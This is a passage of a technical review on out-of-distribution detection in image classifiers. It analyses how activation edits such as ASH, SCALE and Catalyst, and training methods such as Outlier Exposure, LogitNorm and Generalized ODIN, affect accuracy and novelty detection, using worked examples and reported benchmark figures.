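ASH, short for activation shaping, removes the small features and keeps the large ones. For each input it sets the lowest p% of the features to zero. The threshold comes from that input alone, so ASH needs no training data. Djurisic and colleagues tested three treatments of the surviving features. ASH-P leaves them as they are. ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total activation stays what it was before pruning. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where

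r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the surviving features).

ASH-S's success seems odd because ReAct helps by reducing the same activations that ASH-S amplifies. While trying to explain this, Xu and colleagues developed a simpler method, SCALE. It computes r in the same way but uses the pruned features only for that step, then multiplies all the original features by exp(r).

An invented example shows what each edit does. A known input has the features (3, 3, 2, 2), and a novel one has (6, 2, 1, 1), with the same total but most of it in one feature. The sum of the features is a rough stand-in for the energy score here. Pruning removes the lower half of the features.

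| Edit | Known input, sum | Novel input, sum | Known ÷ novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| clip at 3 (ReAct) | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |
| prune (ASH-P) | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| prune, then rescale (ASH-S) | 31.8 | 27.9 | 1.14 |
| rescale only (SCALE) | 52.9 | 34.9 | 1.52 |

The two largest features hold 60% of the total in the known input, so r = 10/6, and 80% in the novel input, so r = 10/8. The known input therefore gets the larger multiplier. ReAct and SCALE both rely on novel inputs concentrating their activation in a few units, but ReAct removes the spikes while SCALE measures their share of the total. Pruning works against both methods because it removes 40% of the total from the known input and only 20% from the novel one.

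Xu and colleagues derive this pattern by modelling the features as Gaussians cut off at zero, with a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation for known inputs. Under those assumptions, the largest features hold a smaller share of the total in known inputs than in novel ones over some range of percentiles. The proof drops a small term and uses a first-order approximation, so the mechanism is plausible but not guaranteed for a given network. Their measurements fit this mechanism. Up to the 85th percentile, pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC and scaling alone raised it, with ASH in between.

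Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone can improve detection. Removing the lowest 60% of features lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 50.3% and raised AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. Pruning therefore doesn't always hurt detection, and Xu and colleagues claim that it does only in some scenarios. The evidence for scaling is much stronger, because both groups' results support it. In the ASH experiments, ASH-S at 90% pruning reached an FPR95 of 22.8%, less than half that of ASH-P at its chosen setting. SCALE, which keeps the scaling but drops the pruning, lowered FPR95 further, to 20.1% on the same four datasets. On near-OOD inputs under the OpenOOD protocol, its AUROC was 81.4%, against 79.6% for ASH-S. ASH-S did slightly better only on Textures, with an FPR95 of 11.9% against 12.9%. Pruning thus adds little to detection once scaling is in place, and it causes a loss of accuracy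 that scaling largely avoids.

Accuracy falls slowly at first as more activations are pruned. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy with ASH-S falls from 76.13% to 76.01% at 65% pruning, 74.98% at 90% and 64.98% at 99%. The network can evidently classify most images from a tenth of its 2,048 penultimate features. ASH-B follows a different pattern because it gives all the surviving features the same value. With no pruning, it sets every feature to the average and the classifier stops working. Its accuracy is highest between 80% and 90% pruning. At 65%, the setting Djurisic and colleagues chose for detection, ASH-B has an accuracy of 74.12% and an FPR95 of 22.7%.

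Even replacing activations with random values lowers accuracy surprisingly little. Djurisic and colleagues pruned 65% of the features and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. Accuracy was still 72.16%, and FPR95 was 45.4%, better than with the plain energy score. The classifier and the detector therefore rely more on which units are active than on their exact values.

Results on ImageNet may understate how much accuracy pruning loses, though. Xu and colleagues report that ASH-S lowers a CIFAR-100 DenseNet's accuracy from 75.04% to 71.65%, a loss of 3.4 points. That network has only 342 penultimate features, and pruning 90% of them leaves about 34 to tell 100 classes apart. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the loss is half a point.

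### When an edit changes the label

An example with two features and two classes shows how these edits affect a label. Let h = (3, 1.2), and let class A have weights (1, 0) and class B have weights (0.2, 1.6). There are no biases in the first three rows of the table, and class B has a bias of 0.6 in the last two.

| Bias of B | Features used | Logit of A | Logit of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
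| 0 | original: (3, 1.2) | 3 | 2.52 | A |
| 0 | clipped at 1: (1, 1) | 1 | 1.80 | B |
| 0 | doubled: (6, 2.4) | 6 | 5.04 | A |
| 0.6 | original: (3, 1.2) | 3 | 3.12 | B |
| 0.6 | doubled: (6, 2.4) | 6 | 5.64 | A |

Clipping flips the label because class A relies on the large feature, which the cap cuts by two thirds, while class B relies on the small one, which the cap barely changes. Pruning can also flip a label, from B to A, by removing the small feature. If that feature were 1.8, B would win by 3.48 to 3 without a bias, but setting it to zero would reduce B's score to 0.6 and A would win.

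Doubling the features keeps the label in the rows without a bias, since it doubles both logits. With a bias it can flip the label, because the bias stays at 0.6 while everything else doubles. For any positive factor s,

W(s h) + b = s (W h + b/s).

Multiplying the features by s gives the same label as dividing the biases by s, because scaling all the logits equally doesn't change which is largest. SCALE multiplies the features by exp(r), where r is at least 1, so the biases keep at most 37% of their original influence. SCALE is certain to preserve every label only if the biases are zero, equal for all classes, or multiplied by the same factor.

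Xu and colleagues write that accuracy is "guaranteed to stay the same", but their formula for SCALE adds the bias b unscaled, so predicted labels can change and the guarantee doesn't strictly hold. They report the same accuracy with and without SCALE for the ImageNet ResNet-50 (76.18%), and also on CIFAR-10 (94.53%) and CIFAR-100 (75.04%). A few labels could still have changed, since gains and losses cancel and a hundredth of a percentage point on ImageNet is about five images. Another of their tables lists the same ResNet-50 with SCALE at 76.13%, so differences of that size mean little. The accuracies probably match because the last layer's biases in these networks are too small to decide many labels. Someone adding SCALE to a different network can test this by counting how many known inputs change label.

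Djurisic and colleagues provide a further check. At the penultimate layer, ASH-P and ASH-S had exactly the same accuracy at every pruning level, although ASH-S multiplies the surviving features and ASH-P does not. Deeper inside the network the equality breaks down, as their ImageNet results with 90% pruning show:

| Edit | Place in the ResNet-50 | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 58.41% | 76.13% |
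| prune | end of block 1 | 93.55% | 28.57% |
| prune | end of block 2 | 70.45% | 62.78% |
| prune | end of block 3 | 63.38% | 75.36% |
| prune and rescale | end of block 3 | 98.51% | 5.21% |
| prune and rescale | end of block 4 | 34.69% | 75.83% |
| prune and rescale | penultimate features | 22.80% | 74.98% |

Adding the rescaling step at the end of block 3 lowers accuracy from 75.36% to 5.21%. Biases in the many later layers may explain the drop. Batch normalization in these layers subtracts and adds constants fixed during training, which act like biases, so scaling the activations at block 3 by a common factor doesn't scale the logits by a common factor. Early pruning also lowers accuracy on its own, because the first blocks detect edges and textures that all later features depend on.

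Early edits also make detection worse, with every edit in blocks 1 to 3 giving a higher FPR95 than no edit. Sun and colleagues found the same for ReAct, which gave an FPR95 of 84.8% when applied after the first block of the ImageNet network and 63.9% after the third.

### Taking the label from the original features

Sun and colleagues point out that the system can avoid the loss of accuracy by classifying inputs from the original features h(x) once the detector has accepted them. The edit then doesn't affect the label, so ID accuracy is exactly that of the unmodified network, whatever the cap. Sun and Li make the same point about DICE, where the label comes from the original last layer and only the score comes from the masked copy.

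Editing the penultimate features adds one more pass through the last layer. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that pass takes about two million multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for the whole network. The system can skip this pass for inputs the detector rejects.

Djurisic and colleagues present ASH as a single pipeline for classification and detection, and they object to the "cumbersome parallel setup" that handles the two separately. Their objection is weak for edits just before the last layer, where the parallel part is only one matrix multiplication. It is stronger for early edits. An edit after block 1 changes the input of every later block, so the system would have to run most of the network twice, once for the label and once for the score. Early edits are also poor at detecting novel inputs, so there is little reason to do the extra computation.

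When the label comes from the original logits and the score is the maximum softmax probability of the edited logits, the two may refer to different classes. The system would then accept an input because of high confidence in class B but return class A as the label. The energy score avoids this mismatch because it sums over all classes. Another solution is to use the edited probability of the reported class, but this is a slightly different score, so its threshold needs to be set again.

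Some benchmark tables list ReAct or ASH with the original network's accuracy, which is correct if the system assigns labels using the original features. Xu and colleagues instead list 75.58% for ReAct, which is the accuracy when the system uses the clipped features to assign labels.

### AdaSCALE and Catalyst

Later methods have mostly kept the scaling but stopped pruning and clipping the features that reach the classifier. SCALE uses the same percentile for every input when it computes r. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) chooses a percentile for each input, based on how much a small disturbance of the image changes its strongest features. Images whose strongest features change a lot are more likely to be novel.

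AdaSCALE selects the 5% of pixel values with the least influence on the predicted class, shifts them, and runs the disturbed image through the network. It adds up the changes in the top 1% of the features and combines them with a correction term based on the size of the disturbed features. It then ranks the result against those from a sample of known images. A sample of ten works nearly as well as one of 5,000. The more stable an input looks, the higher its percentile, the larger its r, and the stronger the boost to its score. AdaSCALE uses the disturbed image only to set the percentile, much as ODIN uses its altered image only to produce a score.

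AdaSCALE has two versions. AdaSCALE-A multiplies the features by exp(r), as SCALE does, but leaves the bias unscaled, which can change the order of the classes. AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits, which already include the bias, by r², so the order of the classes and the predicted label stay the same. Regmi describes both versions as preserving accuracy, but the algebra guarantees this only for AdaSCALE-L. The two detect novel inputs about equally well, with an average near-OOD FPR95 across eight ImageNet networks of 61.2% for AdaSCALE-A and 62.0% for AdaSCALE-L.

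AdaSCALE also shows how much the older edits depend on the network. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, ASH has a far-OOD AUROC of 52.2%, close to chance, and SCALE has 72.3%. Both are below the unedited energy score's 76.3%, while AdaSCALE-A reaches 86.8%. The older edits probably do worse here because a transformer's penultimate features can be negative, unlike a ResNet's. With negative values in the sum, r no longer measures the largest features' share of the activation.

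AdaSCALE's latency is 2.91 times that of SCALE, or 1.56 times if it picks the pixels at random, which works about as well. Regmi tuned the percentile range separately for each network, although tuning only the upper limit gave similar results. In the comparisons in *DAVIS* (2026), which presents another post-hoc method, AdaSCALE was ahead by 4.5 points of FPR95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 but far behind on CIFAR-10, with 39.1% against 15.6% for DAVIS combined with DICE.

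Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, leave the features alone and rescale the score itself. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each penultimate feature is the average of a small grid of activations, called a channel. Averaging discards how uneven the grid was and how high it peaked. Catalyst computes one statistic per channel, either the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum, caps it at a constant c to limit spikes, and adds the results into a single factor:

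γ(x) = Σ_i min(f_i(x), c),

where f_i(x) is the chosen statistic for channel i. The new score is γ(x) · S(x). The caps apply only inside γ, so neither the features nor the logits change. With the plain energy score, Catalyst is therefore a score-only detector, and ID accuracy stays the same by construction.

Catalyst detects novel inputs about as well as clipping does. Hassan and colleagues tested both on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the energy score had an average FPR95 of 57.5%. ReAct lowered it to 30.8%, and Catalyst with channel means lowered it to 28.4%. SCALE did better than either method alone, at 21.9%. The best result, 17.0%, came from applying Catalyst to ReAct's score. This combination uses clipped features, so the system must take its label from the original features to keep full accuracy.

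Catalyst only slightly outperformed SCALE on the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. Hassan and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned similar features for the two datasets.

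## How can a new loss, output layer or outlier data lower accuracy?

An operator who edits a trained network's activations can still compute the label from the original features. A training-time change removes that option because it produces new weights, which the network then uses to compute the label. Unless the operator also keeps the old network, the old accuracy is not guaranteed, and only a test on known inputs can show whether the new network matches it.

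### The argument from a combined loss

Many training-time methods add a novelty term to cross-entropy and minimize the sum:

L(θ) = CE(θ) + λN(θ).

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, CE is the average cross-entropy on the training set, N is the novelty term, and λ > 0 sets its influence. Let θ₀ minimize CE alone and let θ_λ minimize L. Then

CE(θ₀) ≤ CE(θ_λ), because no weights give a lower cross-entropy than θ₀, and

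CE(θ_λ) + λN(θ_λ) ≤ CE(θ₀) + λN(θ₀), because no weights give a lower sum than θ_λ.

Putting the two lines together gives

0 ≤ CE(θ_λ) − CE(θ₀) ≤ λ(N(θ₀) − N(θ_λ)).

The novelty term cannot improve on the best possible fit to the training labels. It worsens that fit by at most λ times the reduction in N, and not at all if one set of weights minimizes both terms.

However, a worse fit to the training labels does not always mean lower test accuracy. Cross-entropy can rise without any predicted label changing. If the probability of the true class drops from 99% to 60%, the loss on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the prediction is still right. Training also rarely reaches the exact minimum of either loss. Most importantly, a network that fits its training labels as closely as possible may have memorized some of them, and a term that hinders memorizing can raise accuracy on new images.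 Engineers add such terms, called regularizers, for this purpose. The effect of a novelty term on accuracy therefore depends on what it penalizes.

### Outliers near the class boundary

Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues that trains on extra images from outside the known classes, uses the novelty term

N = average over outliers x′ of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′),

where K is the number of known classes. The term is lowest when the softmax output on every outlier is flat, with p_k = 1/K for each class. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and they chose these values so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. A small loss in their results is therefore partly a product of that choice.

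They report three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. FPR95 in this table follows their convention and counts known images wrongly rejected.

| Training | Test error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| ordinary, then fine-tuned with outliers | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| with outliers from the start | 4.26% | 6.15% |

Fine-tuning made the classifier wrong on 11 more of the 10,000 test images, and training with outliers from the start made it wrong on 90 fewer. The novelty term's flat target may have improved accuracy by acting as a regularizer, or the network may have learned better features from seeing more images. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned in most of their experiments, because training from the start takes more time and sometimes more memory.

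The likeliest source of harm is an outlier that looks like a known class. Suppose the network cannot tell a group of known images from a group of outliers, so that it must give both the same probabilities. Let a be the weight of the known images in the loss, b the weight of the outliers (including λ), and q_k the share of the known images that belong to class k. The loss on the two groups is

−a Σ_k q_k log p_k − (b/K) Σ_k log p_k,

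and its minimum lies at

p_k = (a q_k + b/K) / (a + b).

This is a blend of the true class shares and a flat distribution. For example, with ten classes, equal weights a = b, and known images that are 60% cats and 40% dogs, the best output without outliers is 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog. With outliers, it is 0.35 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for each of the other eight classes. The order of the classes stays the same, so at the exact minimum of the loss, even an outlier that looks exactly like a known image doesn't change the label.

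However, the outliers halve the gap between cat and dog, and a real network only approximates the minimum, so a smaller error can flip the label. The blend also lowers the top probability of the known images in this region, which makes the detector more likely to reject them. A loss of coverage is therefore more certain here than a loss of accuracy.

Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019), in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, write that training on outliers inevitably reduces confidence on known inputs. The remedy they describe adds a second term to the loss,

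λ₁ (A − average top probability on the training images)²,

where A is the network's accuracy on the training set before fine-tuning. The term pulls average confidence back up to the level that the accuracy justifies. They report that it also raised test accuracy on known inputs, which is some evidence that the loss of confidence had been doing harm.

Training on outliers that look nothing like the known classes does little to improve detection, so an engineer can't avoid the conflict just by choosing such outliers. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a handwritten-digit classifier with either letters or CIFAR photographs as outliers. Training with letters also protected it against the photographs, but training with the photographs did not protect it against letters. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection on text after making their outliers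 more similar to the known text. Otherwise, the network could reduce the loss by learning some trivial difference between the known text and the outliers.

The most instructive outliers lie near the class boundary, where they also interfere most with classification. Hendrycks and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave difficult outliers more weight. This improved detection of the hardest novel inputs and slightly worsened detection of noise, but they didn't measure its effect on accuracy. The harm from outliers that resemble the known classes is therefore inferred from the loss and wasn't tested in their experiments.

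### A limited output range

Some losses need no outliers and instead restrict the network's outputs. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) note that once a network trained with cross-entropy classifies an image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making the logit vector longer. For example, doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the label unchanged but raises the top probability from 67% to 87%. Wei and colleagues found that the vectors grew during training for both known and novel images, which pushed the top softmax probability for both towards one.

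Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector z by its length ‖z‖ and a constant temperature T before computing the loss:

−log [ exp(z_y / (T‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (T‖z‖)) ].

Length no longer affects the loss, so the network can lower it only by turning the vector towards the correct class.

Because the normalized logits can't exceed 1/T in size, the loss on any image has a floor:

loss ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−2/T)).

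With ten classes and T = 1, the loss can't fall below 0.80, so the network can't give the true class a probability above 45%. Training then keeps adjusting the network on images that it already classifies as well as it can. Wei and colleagues used T = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which lowers the minimum loss to about 10⁻²¹, so the restriction barely interferes with classification.

Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm changed accuracy from 94.75% to 94.69% on a Wide ResNet, from 95.01% to 95.14% on a ResNet-34, and from 94.55% to 94.37% on a DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, accuracy changed from 75.23% to 75.12%. None of these differences is large enough to show that LogitNorm lowers accuracy. The average FPR95 of the plain softmax score fell from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues also cite work by Kornblith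 and others in which normalizing the logits raised ImageNet accuracy but made the features less useful for other tasks.

Part of this explanation has experimental support. When Wei and colleagues varied T, large values made detection worse, as they expected, because large values raise the floor. They also tried replacing the normalization with a penalty on logit length, λ‖z‖. This shortened the logits of known and novel images almost equally and raised FPR95 to 57.6%, worse than with ordinary training. With a strong penalty, training sometimes failed to converge. Both tests concern detection, so the claim that a high floor would also reduce accuracy is still a conjecture.

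LogitNorm makes the raw probabilities for known inputs far too low, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error, an average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, rose from 3.2% to 67.0%. Dividing all logits by one well-chosen constant reduced the error to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% that ordinary training reached with the same correction. An operator whose other software uses the probabilities would need to make this correction before switching networks.

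Reciprocal points can also restrict the output. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) gives each class k a learned point P_k that represents everything outside the class. An image belongs to the class whose point is farthest away, so the logit grows with distance:

z_k = γ d(h(x), P_k),

where d measures distance and γ is a scaling constant. The successor, ARPL, appears in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021). It adds a margin constraint that limits how far features may lie from these points, which keeps the space left over for unknown classes small. One version also generates confusing training samples to stand in for unknown classes.

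ARPL aims to reduce the overlap between known and unknown classes without losing accuracy on the known ones. Its design still has two possible sources of conflict. The label depends on large distances, but the margin limits them, and the generated samples lie where the classifier is least certain. It is unclear how much either matters in practice, since a network with enough dimensions may be able to meet all these constraints at once.

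### Shortcuts that lower the loss without better classification

A new output layer can give the network an easier way to reduce its loss than learning to separate the classes. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, observe that an ordinary classifier gives the probability of a class on the assumption that the input is known. By the rule for conditional probability,

p(class | known, x) = p(class and known | x) / p(known | x).

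For a novel input, both quantities on the right might be low, say 0.09 and 0.10, yet their quotient is 0.90. Generalized ODIN builds the same division into the output head:

z_k = u_k(x) / g(x).

The numerator u_k measures how well the features match class k, using an inner product, a negative squared distance or a cosine. The divisor g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same features. The detector uses either the largest u_k or g as its score. The training labels don't specify what u_k and g should each represent, so Hsu and colleagues rely on the structure of the head to encourage the split.

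The divisor g is positive and the same for all classes, so it can't change which class scores highest. Any drop in accuracy must therefore arise during training. Suppose u is 0.3 for the right class and 0.2 for the wrong one. With g = 1, the right class gets a probability of 52% and the loss is 0.64. If the network lowers g to 0.01, the logits u/g become 30 and 20, and the probability rises to 99.995%. The loss then falls almost to zero, and so does the gradient that would have pushed the two values of u further apart.

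The table shows the ID accuracy that Hsu and colleagues measured.

| Known classes | Network | Ordinary head | Inner product ÷ g | Distance ÷ g | Cosine ÷ g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-34 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 78.5% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
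| CIFAR-100, with dropout | ResNet-34 | 78.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| DomainNet photographs | ResNet-34 | 73.6% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 72.2% |

The drop in accuracy is small with ten classes and reaches 2.7 points with 100. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the divisor, g, causes it by offering another way to fit the loss. The inner-product column is a partial test of this. That head differs from an ordinary one mainly in having the divisor, and it still loses 2.5 points on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. However, they also removed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from the numerator, so the divisor may not explain the whole drop.

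The combined-loss argument can't explain this drop. If g settles on a constant, the inner-product head is an ordinary head with rescaled logits, so it can fit the training labels at least as well. The drop must therefore come from how the network trains or how well it generalizes. In the row with dropout, which switches off random features during training to prevent overfitting, the cosine head lowers accuracy by 1.0 points instead of 2.7. This supports overfitting as part of the cause, but doesn't prove that g alone causes the drop.

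Whether novelty detection improves in return for the lost accuracy depends on the novel inputs. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the cosine head and a small ODIN-style change to the image cut FPR95 on house numbers from 81.1% to 23.0%. On DomainNet, where the novel inputs were photographs of the remaining 172 classes in the same style, the cosine head lowered both accuracy and AUROC, which fell from 75.1% with an ordinary softmax score to 69.8%.

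A confidence branch creates a different shortcut. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a second output c(x), between 0 and 1, beside the class probabilities. During training, the network can buy a hint about the right answer by admitting low confidence. The loss uses a blend of the predicted probability and the true label,

p′_y = c p_y + (1 − c),

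and charges for the hint:

loss = −log p′_y − λ log c.

When c = 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. When c is near 0, the network receives almost the whole answer, but the penalty is large. At test time, the network receives no hints. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* explains that the label comes from the ordinary class probabilities and c serves only as the novelty score.

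Hints weaken the gradient on just those images from which the classifier has most to learn. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c to zero shows that the cheapest confidence for a given image is

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p_y)), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

At that confidence, and as long as c is below 1, the push to raise p_y is only λp_y / (1 − p_y) times as strong as under plain cross-entropy. For a hard image with p_y = 0.2, that is a quarter of the usual push with λ = 1, and a fortieth with λ = 0.1. If hints add little to the loss, training therefore does little to make the network learn difficult images.

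DeVries and Taylor saw networks take the free labels instead of learning complex class boundaries, which reduced accuracy. To counter this, they offered hints on only half of each batch, so that hard images sometimes contributed their full gradient. They also adjusted λ throughout training to keep the average confidence penalty near a fixed budget. Otherwise, c often drifted to 1 for every image and stopped being informative. Their explanation for the accuracy loss has better support than most because it rests on observed training runs and on a fix aimed at the supposed cause.

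The branch doesn't have to affect accuracy. An engineer could freeze a trained classifier and train only the layers that compute c, which would make the branch a score-only detector, but those layers would then rely on features that weren't trained for this purpose. Even with joint training, the benefit varies. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the branch had a higher AUROC than the top softmax probability on CIFAR-10 (86.9% against 84.4%) but a lower one on Tiny ImageNet (63.4% against 65.3%).

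### Competition for capacity

A network has a limited number of features, and a novelty task may use some that classification needs. The oldest way to train with outliers gives them a class of their own, usually called a background class. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, however much some of them resemble a known class. Their first alternative, the Entropic Open-Set loss, asks for flat predictions on outliers, as Outlier Exposure does. Their second, Objectosphere, adds a demand on the length of the feature vector:

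- for a known image, λ · max(ξ − ‖h(x)‖, 0)², which penalizes features shorter than ξ;
- for an outlier, λ · ‖h(x)‖², which penalizes any length at all.

If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero gives logits of zero, so the softmax output is equal for every class. An outlier may keep some resemblance to a known class as long as its feature vector is short. Dhamija and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that this may let the network devote its capacity to the known classes instead of learning specific features for unknown ones.

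Training on outliers can also make known classes harder to classify. A feature that responds to both cats and foxes helps to classify cats, but the loss pushes it down whenever a fox appears among the outliers. The network must then find other features for cats. In the digit experiment, the average feature length was lower with Objectosphere than with ordinary training, falling from 32.3 to 2.2 for unknown inputs and from 94.9 to 76.8 for known digits. The softmax output for known digits also became slightly less certain, with its entropy rising from 0.015 to 0.056.

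To compare methods, Dhamija and colleagues count the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly when it wrongly accepts a fixed share of novel ones. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that wrongly accepts 10% of novel images, the results were:

| Training | Novel inputs from CIFAR-100 | Novel inputs are house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| background class | 60.5% | 69.8% |
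| Entropic Open-Set | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| Objectosphere | 63.5% | 68.9% |

The training outliers came from other CIFAR-100 classes. Objectosphere improved on ordinary training in both columns, but it did slightly worse than training with a background class on house numbers, so its supposed advantage in capacity isn't consistent. The measure also doesn't separate wrong labels from wrong rejections. ID accuracy is at least as high as any figure in the table, but for CIFAR-10 that bound is too low to reveal a loss of a few points. The digit experiment gives a tighter bound, with ID accuracy of at least 97.9% under Objectosphere.

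A later application suggests that feature length helps mainly by reducing how many known inputs the classifier rejects. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applies both losses to spectra of scattered light, which are used to identify substances. With the Entropic Open-Set loss and a threshold that rejected every unknown substance, the classifier misclassified no known inputs but rejected 2.37% of them. Objectosphere reduced that share to 0.26%.

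Capacity is also the most plausible cost of CSI, short for contrasting shifted instances, which Tack and others introduced in 2020. Ordinary contrastive training takes two mildly altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and pulls their features together while pushing the features of other images away. For a copy with features v and its partner v⁺, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(v, v⁺)/T) / Σ_v′ exp(sim(v, v′)/T) ],

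where sim is a similarity such as the cosine, and the sum runs over the partner and all the images to push away. CSI adds strongly shifted copies of the same image, such as rotated ones, to those it pushes away. The network must then encode details that the class label alone would not require, and such details may expose a novel input.

However, a mosquito lying on its side in a trap still belongs to the same species. Ignoring orientation helps a classifier of trapped insects, but CSI with rotations trains the network to represent it. A large network might do both by representing orientation in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. It is therefore a conjecture that the two aims conflict when the network's capacity is limited. The conflict should matter most when the chosen shift resembles ordinary variation among known inputs. A more predictable drawback, which Wei and colleagues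 point out, is that contrastive methods can take more computation to train.

### ISH changes only the backward pass

Xu and colleagues, who developed SCALE, also turned its scaling factor into a training method. Intermediate tensor shaping, or ISH, starts from a trained network and fine-tunes it briefly. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. ISH leaves the forward pass alone. In the backward pass, it multiplies the stored penultimate features by exp(r), the factor that SCALE computes from the share of activation in the largest features. For the last layer's weights W, the step becomes

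W ← W − η Σ_i exp(r_i) · (∇z_i) h(x_i)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ∇z_i is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits of training image i. Each image has a single factor exp(r_i), so the method amounts to giving some images more say in the last layer than others. As in SCALE, images with evenly spread activations get a larger factor than images with a few spikes. Xu and colleagues regard the evenly activated images as the most typical of the known classes and want them to shape the classifier most.

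They expect only a minimal loss of accuracy because the forward pass, which computes the label, keeps its form. But training with ISH produces different weights, which also affect the label. A better reason is that ISH adds no competing target. Training on each image still moves the network towards that image's correct label, and if the network fits an image perfectly, ∇z_i is zero and the factor has no effect. The factors matter only where different images would change the weights in different directions, and there the less typical images lose influence.

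The ImageNet results fit this reading. The original ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.13%. Ten more epochs of training with ISH raised it to 76.74%, while ten more epochs of ordinary training raised it to 76.84%. The fair estimate of the loss from ISH is therefore 0.10 points, or about 50 of the 50,000 test images, although ISH would appear to add 0.61 points if compared only with the original network. LogitNorm also beat the original network, reaching 76.45% after 30 extra epochs, but this was 0.39 points below the network with ten more epochs of ordinary training.

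The experiment doesn't show that ISH's effect comes from the choice of images. Because r is at least 1, every factor is at least 2.7, so the last layer also takes longer steps than in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues also used a smaller weight decay, after finding that it improved detection. Giving every image the same factor, with all other settings unchanged, would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the longer steps.

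## What does constraining the latent space cost?

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps novel inputs to the same features as known ones. Some training methods try to prevent it by constraining the latent space, the network's internal representations. This can conflict with training for classification, which favors discarding any information that doesn't help separate the training classes.

Discarding irrelevant information, such as lighting, helps a classifier. A brighter lamp changes most pixels in a photograph of a mosquito but not the species. If brightness affects the logits, it adds noise to them, and the network may associate brightness with a species that happened to be photographed on bright days. A network that ignores brightness avoids both problems, but training may also discard a detail, such as leg colour, that would identify a new species.

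### Feature collapse in two dimensions

Suppose each input consists of two measurements, u and v. Class A lies near (−1, 0), class B near (1, 0), and a novel class near (1, 5). A network whose only feature is h = u classifies every known input correctly, but it also gives novel inputs the same feature as class B, h = 1. A network that keeps both measurements classifies the known inputs equally well and places the novel ones at a distance of 5 from class B. The first network shows feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) points out that feature collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible.

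Keeping v does not lower accuracy here, but it could if v varied among the known inputs, because a small training set may contain chance correlations between v and the class.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this effect with two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost into a line and mapped a point from outside both classes onto one of them. A network with the constraint described below preserved the points' relative distances.

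Some losses directly reward collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks whose last layer is a Gaussian process, a model that compares each input with training examples and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. The loss for these networks includes the penalty

log |K + σ²I|,

where K holds the similarities between the training inputs' features, σ² is a noise level, I is the identity matrix and the bars denote the determinant. For two inputs with similarity s, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − s². With σ² = 0.1, raising s from 0 to 0.9 lowers the penalty from 0.19 to −0.92. The network can therefore reduce its loss by moving training inputs closer together, and the same squeezing can move novel inputs onto them.

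High accuracy doesn't show that a network has avoided collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two models of this kind on CIFAR-10 with the same type of feature network. The models were almost equally accurate, at 93.6% and 93.7%, but on house numbers the first had an AUROC of 49.8%, which is no better than chance, and the second had one of 87.6%. With constrained networks, both models had an AUROC of about 96% and an accuracy of about 95.7%. But the constrained networks also had a more modern architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either improvement came from the constraint.

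### What distance preservation guarantees

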